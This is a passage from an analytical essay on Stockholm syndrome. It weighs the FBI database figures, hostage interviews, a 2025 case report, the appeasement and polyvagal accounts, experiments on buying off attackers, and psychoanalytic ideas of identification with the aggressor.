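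Selective reporting can also occur in scientific journals. A psychiatrist is probably more likely to write up a patient who misses her kidnapper than one who wants him locked up. A literature that consists mostly of case reports can therefore show that the bond sometimes occurs, but it is poor evidence of how common the bond is.

### Where the FBI's 8 per cent comes from

The most familiar estimate of how often the syndrome occurs comes from a July 1999 article by Dwayne Fuselier in the FBI's bulletin. Fuselier thought that police and the public had greatly overemphasized the syndrome. He wrote that 92 per cent of the victims in the FBI's Hostage Barricade Database System (HOBAS), which then held more than 1,200 incidents, had reportedly shown no aspect of it, leaving 8 per cent who had.

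Some of those people had shown only negative feelings towards the police, usually out of frustration with the pace of negotiations, and no warmth towards the captor. They made up about three in eight of the supposed cases. When Fuselier counted them as unaffected, the share without the syndrome rose from 92 to 95 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent is a closer measure of what most people mean by Stockholm syndrome.

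Later accounts often misleadingly describe these people as kidnapping victims. Murphy (2001) explains in *Hostage and Barricade Incidents* that the FBI set up the database after the violent end of the 1993 siege at Waco, Texas, and that it covers two kinds of event. In a hostage incident, someone holds a person against their will and makes substantive demands. In a barricade incident, someone refuses to leave a fortified position or release a victim, but makes no such demands. In one common type of event that combines the two, a man barricades himself in his home and keeps his family there.

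A wife held hostage by her husband may well worry about what the police will do to him. Her concern for him could have begun years before the siege, and an officer filling in a form can't easily tell whether it did. Under the rule that captor and captive must have been strangers, she shouldn't be included in the calculation.

Fuselier's claim also gives a count of incidents (1,200) but percentages of victims, so we can't calculate the number of cases he found by taking 8 per cent of 1,200.

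Police officers supplied the data through a questionnaire that, according to Murphy, an agency completes when an incident ends. *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents* adds that agencies report voluntarily and that the database holds incidents that involved negotiations. SIPR's *Hostage and Crisis Incidents* (2021), a Scottish report on negotiator training, considers HOBAS one of the best-known and most influential databases of its kind but says that it has met with "trenchant criticism".

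Officers who judge victims' feelings probably undercount those who sympathize with their captors. A hostage who feels sorry for her captor may not want to say so to the people who have just arrested him. Some sympathetic passengers from the hijacked TWA flight refused to talk to the officers who had taken the hijackers into custody. A form completed at the end of an incident will also miss feelings that the victim admits only later, as Oldgren did in Stockholm.

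Fuselier's figures therefore show that American police seldom recorded the syndrome in the incidents they reported. That was enough to support his practical point that negotiators should not expect it, but the figures don't measure how many captives come to like their captors, secretly or openly.

In *Common Variables Associated with the Development of Stockholm Syndrome*, De Fabrique, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2007) used the same database to find cases where someone had reported the syndrome, then checked which of its supposed preconditions were present. They found support for some but not all. A case where a bond formed without one of these conditions would show that the condition is unnecessary. But because the researchers looked only at cases with a reported bond, they couldn't show that any condition makes a bond more likely.

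### Interviews with hostages and a simulated kidnapping

Strentz describes a more thorough set of interviews. Five Croatian hijackers seized TWA flight 355 after it left New York on 10 September 1976. They let 34 passengers go in Newfoundland after about three hours and took the other 54 and the crew of seven to Paris, where the hijacking ended 25 hours after it began. Over the next few weeks, interviewers spoke to all but two of these people. They expected to find sympathy for the hijackers among the passengers who had stayed on the plane and none among those who had left early.

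Each passenger's sympathy for the hijackers depended on how the hijackers had behaved towards that passenger, not on the length of captivity. Passengers whom the hijackers had abused wanted the maximum penalty, as did some who had slept through most of the flight. Passengers who had talked with the hijackers about their cause and reasons felt great sympathy, regardless of when they had got off the plane, and some planned to spend their holidays attending the trial.

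Interviewing almost everyone on board makes this stronger evidence than a collection of famous cases, because publicity did not determine who was studied within this one hijacking. However, Strentz does not say how many passengers fell into each group, so his account provides no rate. Talking to the hijackers also may not have caused the sympathy, since passengers partly chose whether to talk, and those already inclined to sympathise were more likely to start a conversation. The two groups also differed from the outset, because the hijackers selected people to release by age and family responsibilities, and some of those who flew on to Paris had volunteered.

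Strentz called the syndrome an automatic response, as far beyond the victim's control as a knee reflex. This is hard to reconcile with his other conclusion, that it is "a logical outgrowth of positive human interaction". His evidence fits the second conclusion much better. Former hostages liked captors who had treated them fairly and hated a captor they called an animal. When interviewers asked whose order they would follow if an armed policeman told them to lie down and a captor told them to stand up, they said it depended on which captor gave the order. People are not very good at predicting what they would do in such a moment. Still, if the hostages were responding to good and bad treatment in the ordinary way, it is less clear that they had a syndrome.

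Long captivity does not always lead hostages to bond with their captors. The Tupamaros, a guerrilla group in Uruguay, held the British ambassador Geoffrey Jackson for 244 days and the American agronomist Claude Fly for 208. Neither man sided with the guerrillas. Fly kept himself apart by writing a 600-page autobiography, and Jackson impressed his guards so much that the group had to keep replacing them.

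The testimony of Gerard Vaders, a newspaper editor held hostage on a Dutch train in December 1975, shows how mixed a captive's feelings can be. The hijackers, South Moluccan militants, tied him up as a human shield for seven hours and chose him as the third person to execute. He asked to give another hostage a message for his family, and began to explain the trouble in his marriage and his feeling that he had failed as a human being. The hijackers insisted on listening. When he said he was ready to die, they told him someone else would go first, and killed a passenger named Bierling.

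Vaders later told Ochberg that he had to fight "a certain feeling of compassion" for his captors. They had given the hostages cigarettes and blankets, and he pitied them as their plans fell apart. But he also knew that they were killers, and he resisted his sympathy and was not converted to their side. If officers used a form to record whether a hostage had positive feelings, Vaders and a devoted follower would get the same entry. His account also doesn't show how many of the other passengers felt as he did.

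For a 1983 paper, Wesselius and DeSarno interviewed seven victims of a hostage incident and judged that one had developed the syndrome. She reportedly had more positive contact with the hostage-taker than anyone else, which agrees with the TWA interviews about the importance of contact. One in seven is almost useless as an estimate of frequency, because judging one victim differently would have changed the rate from 14 per cent to either zero or 29.

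Because researchers can't ethically take people hostage, Auerbach and colleagues, who included Strentz, simulated captivity in a 1994 experiment. According to Winiarski and colleagues, the experimenters trained one group to detach themselves from the stress by concentrating on feelings that did not fit the situation, and to influence the captors by being assertive. Participants tended to adjust better when they saw their captors as friendlier and less dominant.

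This result doesn't show whether seeing the captors as friendly helped people cope or whether coping well made the captors seem less alarming. Participants could also adjust well without taking the captors' side. Most importantly, they knew that nobody would kill them, so the experiment lacked the first of Graham's preconditions. It is better evidence about how people handle stress than about real captives' loyalties.

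### Why the rates disagree

Reported rates of Stockholm syndrome range from zero to 82 per cent. The zero comes from a 1989 survey of 600 police agencies by the FBI and the University of Vermont. No agency reported a case in which emotional involvement between a victim and a captor had interfered with a police assault or put it at risk. That is much narrower than feeling sympathy, since a hostage could be very fond of her captor and still lie down when armed police burst in.

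The 82 per cent figure, from a study by Mirabella and Trudeau that Olin and Born cite, is the share of hostage incidents in which someone reported fear or anger towards the authorities. This is only one of the three parts of the police definition, and the one that requires no good feeling for the captor. The figure counts incidents, not people, so one angry hostage in a large group might be enough to include an incident. Olin and Born objected that Mirabella and Trudeau did not say whether this was a normal level of hostility to the police or one that the police had deliberately encouraged.

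The one-in-seven figure falls in between because it comes from two interviewers' clinical judgement of a few people from a single incident. Fuselier's 5 per cent comes from forms from many police agencies, so averaging these numbers would make no sense.

Even in the original siege, it is unclear how many hostages had the syndrome. Olin and Born argued that only some of the Stockholm hostages had bonded, and only with Olofsson, and that they feared Olsson throughout. They were right that people under the same pressure react differently, but they went too far in ruling out any bond with Olsson, given how warmly the hostages parted from him. If careful readers can't agree on who had the syndrome in Stockholm, police officers filling in forms in hundreds of places are unlikely to apply the term consistently.

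### A case report from 2025

Clinicians still use the label even though it has no agreed criteria. *A Case of Post-traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) Complicated by Stockholm Syndrome* (Alshwaiheen, Saleh and Alani, 2025) describes a 39-year-old patient in Bahrain whose husband was jealous, controlling and sometimes violent. After a fire in her flat in early 2024, which she suspected he had started, she reported him to the authorities and he moved out. He began to stalk her. She was afraid to let him in but kept taking his calls. A month later he got into the flat and stabbed her three times in the neck and head.

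She survived after three operations and developed flashbacks, nightmares and severe anxiety. At her first psychotherapy session, she said she felt sympathy for him and no hatred, and that this confused her. Over five or six months on medication, her PTSD improved and her concern for him grew. She spoke to him regularly by telephone while he was in prison, thought his 15-year sentence was too long, and decided to drop the charges. Alshwaiheen and colleagues took this as a strong indication of Stockholm syndrome, although they acknowledge that the syndrome has no validated diagnostic criteria.

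Her sympathy seems real. She expressed it while he was in prison and acted on it without any demand from him, as far as the report shows. But he was the one locked up, and she had been living apart from him when he attacked her. She had gone to the authorities herself, and the report mentions no hostility towards them. Of the three features of the syndrome that Alshwaiheen and colleagues list, the report documents only her good feeling for him. She had been in a relationship with him since 2020, so some of that feeling may have been left over from the marriage.

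They also suggest that recovery from PTSD may contribute to Stockholm syndrome. One patient without a comparison can't support that, and they concede that she was already expressing sympathy at her first session. They also mention studies of kidnap victims that found no significant association between the two conditions. Critics object that the label discredits victims. Here it also adds very little to the statement that the patient felt sorry for the man who had stabbed her and wanted the charges dropped, and it could mislead a colleague into thinking that she had been a captive.

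## Realistic fear and appeasement as alternative explanations

A captive can show all the behavior that people call Stockholm syndrome without having a disorder. She may fear the police because they are about to do something dangerous, and this realistic fear would explain the hostility to police in Ochberg's definition. She may also be friendly to her captor because it makes him less likely to shoot her. Such appeasement would explain what looks like affection for him, which is another part of the definition.

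### Whether the Stockholm hostages were right to fear the police

Kristin Enmark has long said that she had good reason to fear a rescue. In her account, the police handled the siege so badly that the hostages had to negotiate for their own lives. Officers aimed at the robbers with the hostages in the line of fire, and she thought Nils Bejerot's tactics were making the two men more agitated. She also recalls that when she asked Olof Palme to let the group leave, he told her she would have to be content with having died at her post.

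Much of the record supports her. The strongest support is that the police decided to use gas even though Olsson had threatened that anyone who passed out would hang. Less than a year earlier, nine Israeli hostages had died near Munich in a failed police rescue, so it was plausible that a rescue could kill the hostages.

Enmark could fear the police more than the robbers without thinking the robbers harmless. Olsson created the danger by walking into the bank with a submachine gun, but a hostage has to judge which event in the next few hours is most likely to kill her. A gunman who hopes to drive away has a reason to keep his hostages alive, and he may lose that reason once the police attack.

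It is harder to say whether she judged the danger correctly. All four hostages survived, but one outcome can't show how likely a worse one was. Olsson also caused some of their fear by telling them that the gas would damage their brains. A hostage who believes this may be reasoning well from information that her captor has partly chosen. She will look to an outsider much like someone who identifies with him, since in both cases she comes to see the siege as he does. If she was only misinformed, though, better information should change her mind.

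The Canadian therapist Allan Wade, who interviewed Enmark decades after the siege, argues that people always resist violence in some way, though often too discreetly for others to notice. He sees Enmark's telephone calls and her cooperation with the robbers as sensible efforts to keep people alive. In his view, Bejerot treated these efforts as symptoms, and his diagnosis drew attention away from how the police had acted.

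Enmark had lived with the label for about forty years by then, which could have affected her memory. But she did not invent her fear of the police later, because she told reporters during the siege that she was more afraid of them than of the robbers. Wade's argument is weaker in its starting assumption that every victim resists by definition, since it is then hard to see what a captive could do that would count as sincere sympathy.

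The Australian journalist Jess Hill argues in *See What You Made Me Do* (2019), a book about domestic abuse, that the authorities, guided by Bejerot, put the hostages in more danger during the siege than the robbers did. She concludes that the syndrome is a misogynistic idea founded on a lie. Bejerot had a motive to discredit Enmark, who had criticised him in public, but that doesn't show that he disbelieved his own diagnosis.

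### The charge that the label discredits victims

Enmark told Salon that she had always felt she did something wrong, because "you're not healthy when you have a syndrome." She added that once people say she and the other women had it, "you don't have to pay attention to what they say." She had made specific, checkable complaints about a police operation, and the diagnosis gave people an excuse not to check them.

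The sociologists Michael Adorjan, Tony Christensen, Benjamin Kelly and Dorothy Pawluch examine how people use the term in *Stockholm Syndrome as Vernacular Resource* (2012). They treat it as everyday language that helps people make sense of puzzling loyalties, whatever its standing in psychiatry. The label is useful in an argument because, when a woman denies being a victim, it lets others treat her denial as another symptom. The brainwashing argument treated Patricia Hearst's taped denial in much the same way.

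Some former captives object to the term "Stockholm syndrome." A man abducted Elizabeth Smart from her home in Utah when she was 14, and she spent nine months in captivity. In the Elizabeth Smart Foundation's podcast episode *Fight, Flight, Freeze, or Appease*, she recalls that people often said after her rescue that she had Stockholm syndrome. She found it absurd that anyone could think she loved a man she describes as evil and frightening, and says she did what she did to stay alive. Two strangers kidnapped Jaycee Dugard at a school bus stop in 1991 and held her until 2009. In the Polyvagal Institute's course *Replacing Stockholm Syndrome with a New Framework of Appeasement*, she says the label came from the media and is degrading to survivors and their families.

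The psychologist Rebecca Bailey, who has worked with Dugard, thinks the term reflects a male view of female victims. She tells Smart that nobody would say a prisoner of war had fallen in love with his captor. This is partly true. People did accuse American prisoners in Korea of going over to the enemy, but they usually called it brainwashing, which puts more of the blame on the captor. However, police writers applied "Stockholm syndrome" to male hostages from the beginning.

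The best test of Bailey's claim would be to compare how people describe men and women who behaved alike in captivity. The Stockholm hostages allow only a very small comparison. Sven Säfström agreed to let Olsson shoot him in the leg and called Olsson "an emergency God", yet Salon reports that the public scrutinised one woman in particular, Enmark. That fits the charge of bias, although Enmark was also the hostage the whole country had heard arguing with the prime minister.

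Amy Grubb, a forensic psychologist, is more concerned about abused partners. In the University of Gloucestershire's *'Stockholm Syndrome' label unfairly blames survivors, forensic psychologist warns on 53rd anniversary* (August 2026), she says the label can make a woman who stays with a violent man seem irrational, or even responsible for her own attachment. The woman may have no money of her own or nobody to turn to, and trying to leave can increase the risk that he will kill her.

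These are good reasons to avoid the term, but they are not evidence about what captives feel, because an insulting name can still refer to something real. The Polyvagal Institute acknowledges that some earlier theorists thought the concept might help people see survivors' behaviour as normal.

### What fear of the police does not explain

At the end of the siege, Enmark refused to leave the vault before the two robbers because she thought the police would shoot the men. Realistic fear explains why she expected the shooting, but not why she wanted to prevent it. A hostage who only feared the police would have had good reason to leave first.

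After her release, Elisabeth Oldgren was puzzled that she didn't hate the robbers, which is also hard to explain as a reasoned judgement about the police. Someone who had deliberately pretended to like Olsson would have known why. But the absence of hatred doesn't show that she loved him. Olsson had frightened her badly and had also been kind to her in small ways, and she may have expected the fear to affect her feelings more than the kindness did.

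Enmark later had a relationship with one of the robbers, widely reported to have been Clark Olofsson, and people often cite it as proof that she had the syndrome. It began years after the siege, so it is poor evidence of what she felt in the vault. But it counts against the idea that every sign of warmth was a survival tactic, since she no longer needed to placate anyone. Olofsson was also the easier of the two robbers to like, having calmed everyone down when he arrived. Her case is therefore some evidence of lasting sympathy for a particular man, but hardly any evidence that she accepted the robbers' cause.

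### Submission when escape is blocked

An animal that cannot beat or escape a stronger rival can still submit. The psychiatrists Chris Cantor and John Price proposed in 2007, in *Traumatic entrapment, appeasement and complex post-traumatic stress disorder*, that people in captivity use the same defence. They compared selected research on hostages and victims of domestic abuse with research on how mammals and reptiles, especially chimpanzees, respond to threats.

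Persaud (2014), in *Dr Raj Persaud in Conversation with Dr Chris Cantor*, summarises appeasement as a combination of pacification, conciliation and submission that makes a dangerous situation less dangerous. Two ideas from the study of animal behaviour help explain how it might work. In "reverted escape", an animal flees from a dominant member of its group but then returns to it, because leaving the group altogether would be worse. In "conditional reconciliation", the dominant animal makes peace only after the other has shown that it accepts the lower rank.

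If people respond similarly, a captive who can't escape might approach the person threatening her and try to be on good terms with him. Neither running away nor freezing would produce that behaviour. She might also have to appease him constantly. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Women held for 30 years in slavery* describes captors who make ambiguous and confusing threats, so that their victims never know what to expect. A captive who can't tell what will anger her captor can't safely wait until he is angry to appease him.

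The comparison with chimpanzees makes this account plausible, but it doesn't show that humans inherited the response. A person could work out that grovelling to a gunman is wise without having an instinct to do it. Cantor and Price also relied on the "triune brain" model, in which newer layers of the brain sit on top of an ancient reptilian one. Many neuroscientists now reject this account of how brains evolved.

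Persaud reports their suggestion that appeasement may be hardwired and beyond a captive's control, and that people therefore shouldn't condemn her for it. That conclusion holds even if appeasement is deliberate, because a hostage who calmly decides to flatter a man with a submachine gun has done nothing wrong.

Cantor and Price accepted that some captives show Stockholm syndrome and that their positive relationship with the captor may last beyond release. They thought that appeasement helps to explain the syndrome. They also proposed that appeasement underlies complex PTSD, a condition that can follow prolonged abuse or captivity.

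### The proposal to replace the term

Bailey, Dugard, Smith and Porges (2023) went further in *Appeasement* and proposed dropping the name "Stockholm syndrome" altogether. They use "appeasement" to describe how survivors "may appear emotionally connected" with their perpetrators in order to calm them and so adapt to a life-threatening situation. The word "appear" allows that a captive can seem attached without feeling any attachment.

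Porges explains the idea in NICABM's *What's Happening in the Nervous System of Patients Who "Please and Appease"*, a video for therapists. He distinguishes appeasing from giving in, which is only doing as one is told. A captive who appeases persuades the captor that she is on his side and won't run away or hurt him. Porges says appeasing has "a duplicitous aspect". Three abduction survivors he was talking to all strongly resented the idea of Stockholm syndrome, and he was struck by the difference between how such people had behaved and what they told him they had felt.

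Bailey and Porges describe the captive's role in appeasement rather differently. Bailey tells Smart that appeasement is not conscious and that the nervous system takes over. She mentions a survivor who realised within ten minutes that she needed to climb on to the sofa and talk to her attacker, but describes it as an unconscious process. Porges says that appeasement puts the ordinary system for connecting with other people into "a more voluntary mode". In *The Fawning and Appeasement Survival Responses*, Sharpe quotes the psychotherapist Cathy Malchiodi, who prefers the word "feign" because some of the people she works with pretended on purpose.

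Appeasement is probably deliberate in some cases and automatic in others. In *Understanding Resistance Among Survivors of Domestic Violence and Abuse*, a British study, one woman says she stayed silent because she knew it suppressed her partner's anger, and that she was gradually planning her way out. Other women gave up hobbies, some to avoid conflict and some without quite noticing, because they were always thinking about how to keep a partner happy. This difference affects how much weight to give a captive's own explanation. The woman who used silence as a tactic can say so afterwards, but someone who appeased automatically may not know why she was friendly and might reasonably conclude that she liked her captor.

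The journal classifies *Appeasement* as a review article. Bailey and colleagues did not measure anyone's physiology during captivity or compare captives who appeased with those who didn't. They criticise Stockholm syndrome for its scarce empirical support, but their alternative does not yet have much more. Unlike Bejerot's diagnosis, the proposal includes the judgement of a former captive, Dugard, who co-wrote it. Her experience is good evidence that the Stockholm syndrome label can misdescribe a survivor, but it can't show how other captives felt or which nerves were involved.

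In a letter to the journal, *History of the term 'appeasement'*, Schlote (2023) disputed what Bailey and colleagues had said about the concept's origins in research on mammals.

### Polyvagal theory and its critics

The vagus nerve runs from the brainstem to the heart, lungs and gut, and its functions include slowing the heart. In 1994, Porges proposed polyvagal theory, in which two vagal pathways of different evolutionary ages do different jobs. The newer one, the ventral vagal pathway, has fibres with a fatty coating that speeds up their signals. It keeps the heart calm and works with the nerves of the face and voice, so that a person can talk, listen and reassure others. Porges calls this the social engagement system. When the nervous system detects danger, another set of nerves prepares the body to fight or run. If neither is possible, the older vagal pathway, whose fibres have no coating,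 may shut the body down, and the person freezes or faints.

According to Bailey, a captive who appeases is extremely frightened but can still use the ventral vagal pathway to be sociable. This does not fit easily with how others usually explain polyvagal theory. *Teacher stress in social interactions in the light of polyvagal theory* treats a perception of safety as central to activating social engagement. *Breath-centered virtual mind-body medicine reduces COVID-related stress in women healthcare workers* goes further and states that the social engagement network "cannot function" when a person faces a threat to life and can neither fight nor escape, which is almost exactly a hostage's position.

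Bailey answers that some survivors may be "super regulators", with an innate ability to stay composed in extreme danger. Porges similarly says that appeasement requires a resilient nervous system and isn't available to everyone. They could be right, but the theory then fits both a captive who chats with her captor and one who collapses. To test it, researchers would need to identify super regulators before seeing how they behave under threat.

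Other scientists dispute the physiology itself. The psychophysiologist Paul Grossman argued in a 2023 paper that the evidence probably refutes all five of the theory's basic premises. One evolutionary objection is that physiologists have found coated vagal fibres in lungfish, along with a link between breathing and heart rate once thought unique to mammals. Grossman also sees little evidence that the older pathway dramatically slows the heart in frightened mammals, as the theory claims.

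According to *The Relevance of Heart Rate Variability for Hypnotherapy and Psychotherapy*, Porges thinks that many of his critics have misunderstood or misrepresented the theory. He defends its evolutionary claim by saying that he was describing how mammals combine control of the heart with control of the face and voice, which lungfish don't do. In *The vagal paradox*, Porges (2023) adds that he first presented the theory as a speculative challenge for colleagues to expand, refine or refute, and that feedback from researchers and clinicians has since helped clarify its principles. The narrower claim about mammals is harder to refute with evidence from lungfish, but it still needs direct evidence that the two pathways produce the behaviour attributed to them, which the theory's popularity with thousands of therapists doesn't provide.

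The case for appeasement does not depend on whether Porges or Grossman is right. People flattered dangerous rulers long before anyone had a theory of the vagus nerve, and Cantor and Price explained submission in captivity without Porges's theory. If Grossman is right, Bailey and colleagues lose their explanation of how appeasement happens in the body and most of their grounds for calling "appeasement" a more scientific term. Even if Porges is right, researchers would still need evidence that a particular captive was appeasing the captor rather than feeling sincere sympathy.

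### Whether appeasement works

Olsson's remark that the hostages had made it hard for him to kill them is probably the best-known evidence that appeasement can save lives. He told the reporter Daniel Lang that they had done everything he told them to, and that there had been nothing to do but get to know one another. By his account, obedience and acquaintance protected them, and they may not have needed to show him any special warmth. But he was speaking after his arrest, when it suited him to say that he had grown reluctant to kill.

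Grubb, who researches police negotiation, compares captives with the officers who try to free them. Negotiators listen carefully and build trust with a hostage-taker to influence what he does. A captive may do something similar, knowingly or not, and may get food, water or medical care as well as a lower risk of violence. The comparison is useful because nobody would diagnose a negotiator with a syndrome for being friendly to a gunman. But a negotiator usually speaks from a safe distance and has armed police behind him. A captive has neither advantage, so the success of negotiators doesn't show how often the same approach would work for captives.

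The Canadian journalist Amanda Lindhout's account shows how limited the protection can be. In *Healing in forgiveness* (Porterfield and Lindhout, 2014), she tells a psychologist about her 460 days as a hostage in Somalia. Her first instinct was to make her captors see her as a person, so while they were still driving away she told the driver about Canada and her respect for Islam. On the eleventh day, she and her colleague Nigel Brennan "went through the motions" of converting, because she thought their captors would feel obliged to allow it. She took a new name, learned to pray and read the Koran, and used the Koran to talk to the young men and find out how they justified the kidnapping. She hoped to win some respect and humane treatment.

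After the two hostages were separated, they escaped through a bathroom window and ran to a mosque. Their captors caught them and punished them harshly. They chained Lindhout in a dark room, beat her and sexually assaulted her. She says that at one point all of them joined in an act after which they could not treat her as a human being again, because they would have had to face what they had done. She was released after the families paid a ransom. Nobody can know how her captors would have treated her if she had been hostile from the start. But getting to know them did not protect her once they were angry, and if she is right about their motives, a captor who has already hurt someone has a reason to stop seeing her as a person.

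Stories like these come from survivors. Captives who were killed despite trying to charm their captors can't tell theirs, so the cases we hear about probably make appeasement look more successful than it is. Appeasement can also move the danger to someone else. Gerard Vaders may have lived because his captors heard him talk about his marriage, but they then shot another passenger.

### The Leiden experiments

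Experiments can avoid relying only on survivors' accounts, but their stakes are much lower. *Peaceful alternatives to asymmetric conflict*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University (Reddmann, 2024), reports two experiments, conducted with colleagues, on whether people can buy off an attacker. In the first, 144 people played in fixed pairs for 15 rounds. In each round, the attacker and the defender each started with 30 units of money and secretly decided how much to spend on attack or defence. Both lost whatever they spent. If the attacker spent more than the defender, the attacker took everything the defender had left. Otherwise, each player kept their remaining money. In half the pairs, the defender could first give the attacker some money.

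If the attacker spends *a*, the defender spends *d* and the gift is *t*, an attacker who wins ends up with (30 + *t* − *a*) + (30 − *t* − *d*), which is 60 − *a* − *d*. The gift cancels out because a winner would have taken that money anyway. But an attacker who stays peaceful keeps 30 + *t*, so a larger gift leaves less to gain by attacking. The risk for the defender is that the gift also gives the attacker more to spend on an attack and leaves less for defence.

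Pairs in which gifts were possible fought less. Attackers spent about 10.7 units a round, compared with 16.2 in the other pairs, and defenders spent about 12.2 instead of 18.8. Both sides ended up richer, though attackers won about a third of the rounds whether or not gifts were possible. Defenders made gifts in only a fifth of rounds, at an average of 8.8 units.

The gifts did the defenders little good. In rounds with a gift, attackers spent about as much on attack as in rounds without one, while defenders lowered their defences by more than 4 units. The attackers' success rate was 48 per cent in rounds with a gift and 31 per cent in rounds without, and defenders earned about 6 units instead of 11. However, defenders chose when to give and may have done so when they already expected trouble, so the gifts may not have caused these worse results.

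The average also hid a split among the 23 attackers who ever received a gift. In the rounds when they received one, 11 spent less on attack and 12 spent more, in both cases by about 7 units on average. Chance would also produce an even split if gifts had no effect, so this is weak evidence that there are two types of people. The consistency of each attacker's response is slightly better evidence, since 11 regularly spent less after a gift, 5 regularly spent more, and 7 followed no clear pattern.

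The second experiment tested whether the difference lay in the attackers' character. Researchers asked people what they would do after gifts of various sizes, and measured how willing they were to give up money for a stranger. After careless or confused participants were removed, 85 attackers and 117 defenders remained. On average, attackers spent slightly more after small gifts (11.8 units after a gift of 5 and 11.3 after a gift of 10) than after no gift (10.6). Spending fell steeply only after gifts of 15 units or more. Gifts that large left the defender with much less to take or to defend it with, so even a purely selfish attacker would have cut back. But the more generous attackers were less aggressive than the others at every gift size, and the gap was widest after small gifts.

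Defenders who gave something expected attackers to spend about 1.1 units less, but cut their own defence by 2.8 units. A captive who gets on well with her captor could also lower her guard too much, for instance by passing up a chance to escape.

Unlike hostages, the players risked only a few pounds, and they never talked or shared a room, which might have helped them see each other as people. Their gifts of money also gave the attackers more means to attack, which a kind word to a captor doesn't do. Even so, the experiments support the modest claim that the result of appeasement depends a great deal on who receives it, and this fits the hostage cases. A captive usually can't find out in advance what sort of person her captor is.

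### Warmth that outlasts the danger

If friendliness towards a captor is only a way of calming him, it should fade when he can no longer hurt anyone. Two cases don't fit this very well. The Stockholm hostages visited the robbers in prison, and the woman in Bahrain whom Alshwaiheen and colleagues treated grew more concerned for her former husband while he was in prison for stabbing her.

Appeasement can explain some of these cases. A captor in prison may still seem dangerous, and a habit of placating him may outlast the threat. One woman in the British study used to wear a top she hated because her partner liked it. She still had it in her wardrobe and couldn't say why. Her story shows that traces of appeasement can remain without affection, so lasting behaviour alone doesn't prove lasting warmth. But a habit of pleasing someone is a poor explanation when a former captive says she feels sorry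 for her captor and has nobody to please by saying it.

Lindhout describes feeling sympathy, in the sense used here, for a captor while she was still held, and this feeling doesn't fit the definition of appeasement. While the captor she hated most was abusing her, she remembered what he had told her about the war, including how he found a piece of his aunt's leg after an explosion. She suddenly felt compassion for him, which confused her. She kept returning to the feeling afterwards because it brought relief from her hatred. It was private and did not calm him, since the abuse went on. It helped her endure what he was doing, but she never thought it was right. During her captivity she also deliberately pretended to have converted.

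*SPECTRA*, a study of violence in relationships in India, cites the psychiatrist Judith Herman's view that prolonged coercion can lead a person to adapt to the perpetrator's demands "at times willingly and even gratefully". This gratitude might begin as an act and become sincere, or be sincere from the start. Appeasement could explain why a captive begins to behave warmly, but some further mechanism would be needed to explain why she comes to feel warmth.

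The case for replacing the term "Stockholm syndrome" rests largely on taking captives' own accounts seriously. Smart says she never loved her captor, and there is no good reason to contradict her. Lindhout's account of her compassion and the Bahraini patient's account of her sympathy deserve the same treatment. A psychologist who told either woman that her feeling was really just appeasement would be dismissing her account, much as Bejerot dismissed Enmark's.

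## Identification with the aggressor and traumatic bonding

In the 1930s, psychoanalysts suggested how a threat could change a victim's feelings and outlook as well as her behaviour. Two psychologists in Canada suggested a different explanation in 1981. According to both explanations, the victim's feelings and outlook really do change, and the change can outlast the threat.

### Two meanings of "identification with the aggressor"

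The Hungarian psychoanalyst Sándor Ferenczi described identification with the aggressor at a congress in Wiesbaden in September 1932 and published the paper in German the following year. The English translation, *Confusion of the Tongues Between the Adults and the Child* (Ferenczi, 1949), discusses children whom an adult has sexually assaulted. Ferenczi thought that extreme fear keeps these children from feeling the hatred and disgust one would expect, because they are too weak to protest even in thought. They instead submit to the adult "like automata", guessing and satisfying each of his wishes.

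Ferenczi believed that the child then takes the adult into his own mind, which psychoanalysts call introjection. Once the attacker is a figure in the child's imagination, the child can alter him, and so preserve the affectionate relationship they had before. But the child also takes over the adult's guilt. He feels both innocent and to blame, and stops trusting his own senses.

Ferenczi came to this theory through patients who accepted his interpretations with almost helpless compliance and seemed to sense his moods. He concluded that they identified with him because they did not dare to criticise him. When he began to admit his mistakes to them, they improved. This is weak evidence about children, since it comes from one analyst's impressions of adults. He also told compliant patients that they were secretly angry with him, and when most of them energetically denied it, he attributed the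 denial to identification too, so it is hard to see what answer could have counted against his theory.

He did not think the victim's devotion was wholehearted. He wrote that submissiveness and even adoration hide "an ardent desire to get rid of this oppressive love".

The child analyst Anna Freud used the same phrase for something else. *The Ego and the Mechanisms of Defence* (1936) describes a girl who was afraid to cross a dark hall because of ghosts. She overcame her fear by making strange gestures as she ran, and told her little brother that he only had to pretend to be the ghost. By imitating what frightens her, the child goes from being threatened to making the threat.

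Anna Freud connected identification with the aggressor to the growth of conscience. A child who has absorbed an adult's criticism may direct it at other people before he learns to apply it to himself. Yorke, in *Identification with the Aggressor*, mentions a boy who attributed his own troublesome curiosity to his mother, reversing the roles of parent and child. Anna Freud's theory shares some vocabulary with Ferenczi's. The Italian article *Anna Freud, Ferenczi e l'identificazione con l'aggressore* points out that she also wrote of introjection and of a traumatic experience.

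A hostage who identified with a gunman in Ferenczi's sense would study his face and bring him what he wanted before he asked. One who identified with him in Anna Freud's sense would start shouting orders at the other hostages, and would not need to like him to do so.

Frankel (2002) extends Ferenczi's idea to people who have not suffered severe trauma. He suggests that isolation, or merely being subject to a greater power, may be enough to produce the response, and calls it a typical tactic of people in a weak position. This broader account covers more cases but makes the response harder to distinguish from appeasement.

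### Bruno Bettelheim and the concentration camps

The most influential claim that captives adopt their captors' values came from Bruno Bettelheim, an Austrian Jew whom the Nazis held in Dachau and Buchenwald for nearly a year in 1938 and 1939. After emigrating to the United States, he claimed in "Individual and Mass Behavior in Extreme Situations" (1943) that prisoners who had been in the camps for three years or more came to resemble their guards.

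According to Bettelheim, these long-term prisoners copied the guards' insults and were sometimes as harsh as the guards towards newcomers. Some kept obeying a pointless order to wash the insides of their shoes after the guards had stopped enforcing it. Others tried to dress like the guards. Henderson (1994), in *He Loves Me; He Loves Me Not*, a thesis on abused women, repeats Bettelheim's report that prisoners sewed scraps of material together to imitate SS uniforms. Most of this behaviour is closer to the imitation Anna Freud described than to the submission Ferenczi described.

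Bettelheim gathered his evidence while he was a prisoner. He could not keep notes, so he memorised his observations and wrote them up after his release. He estimated that he had come into contact with about 1,500 prisoners, but he did not count how many behaved in these ways. He acknowledged that he knew at first hand how a new prisoner felt but could only observe long-term prisoners from outside. In the same article, he reported that prisoners who imitated the guards sometimes defied them with extraordinary courage, which is difficult to reconcile with a thorough change of values.

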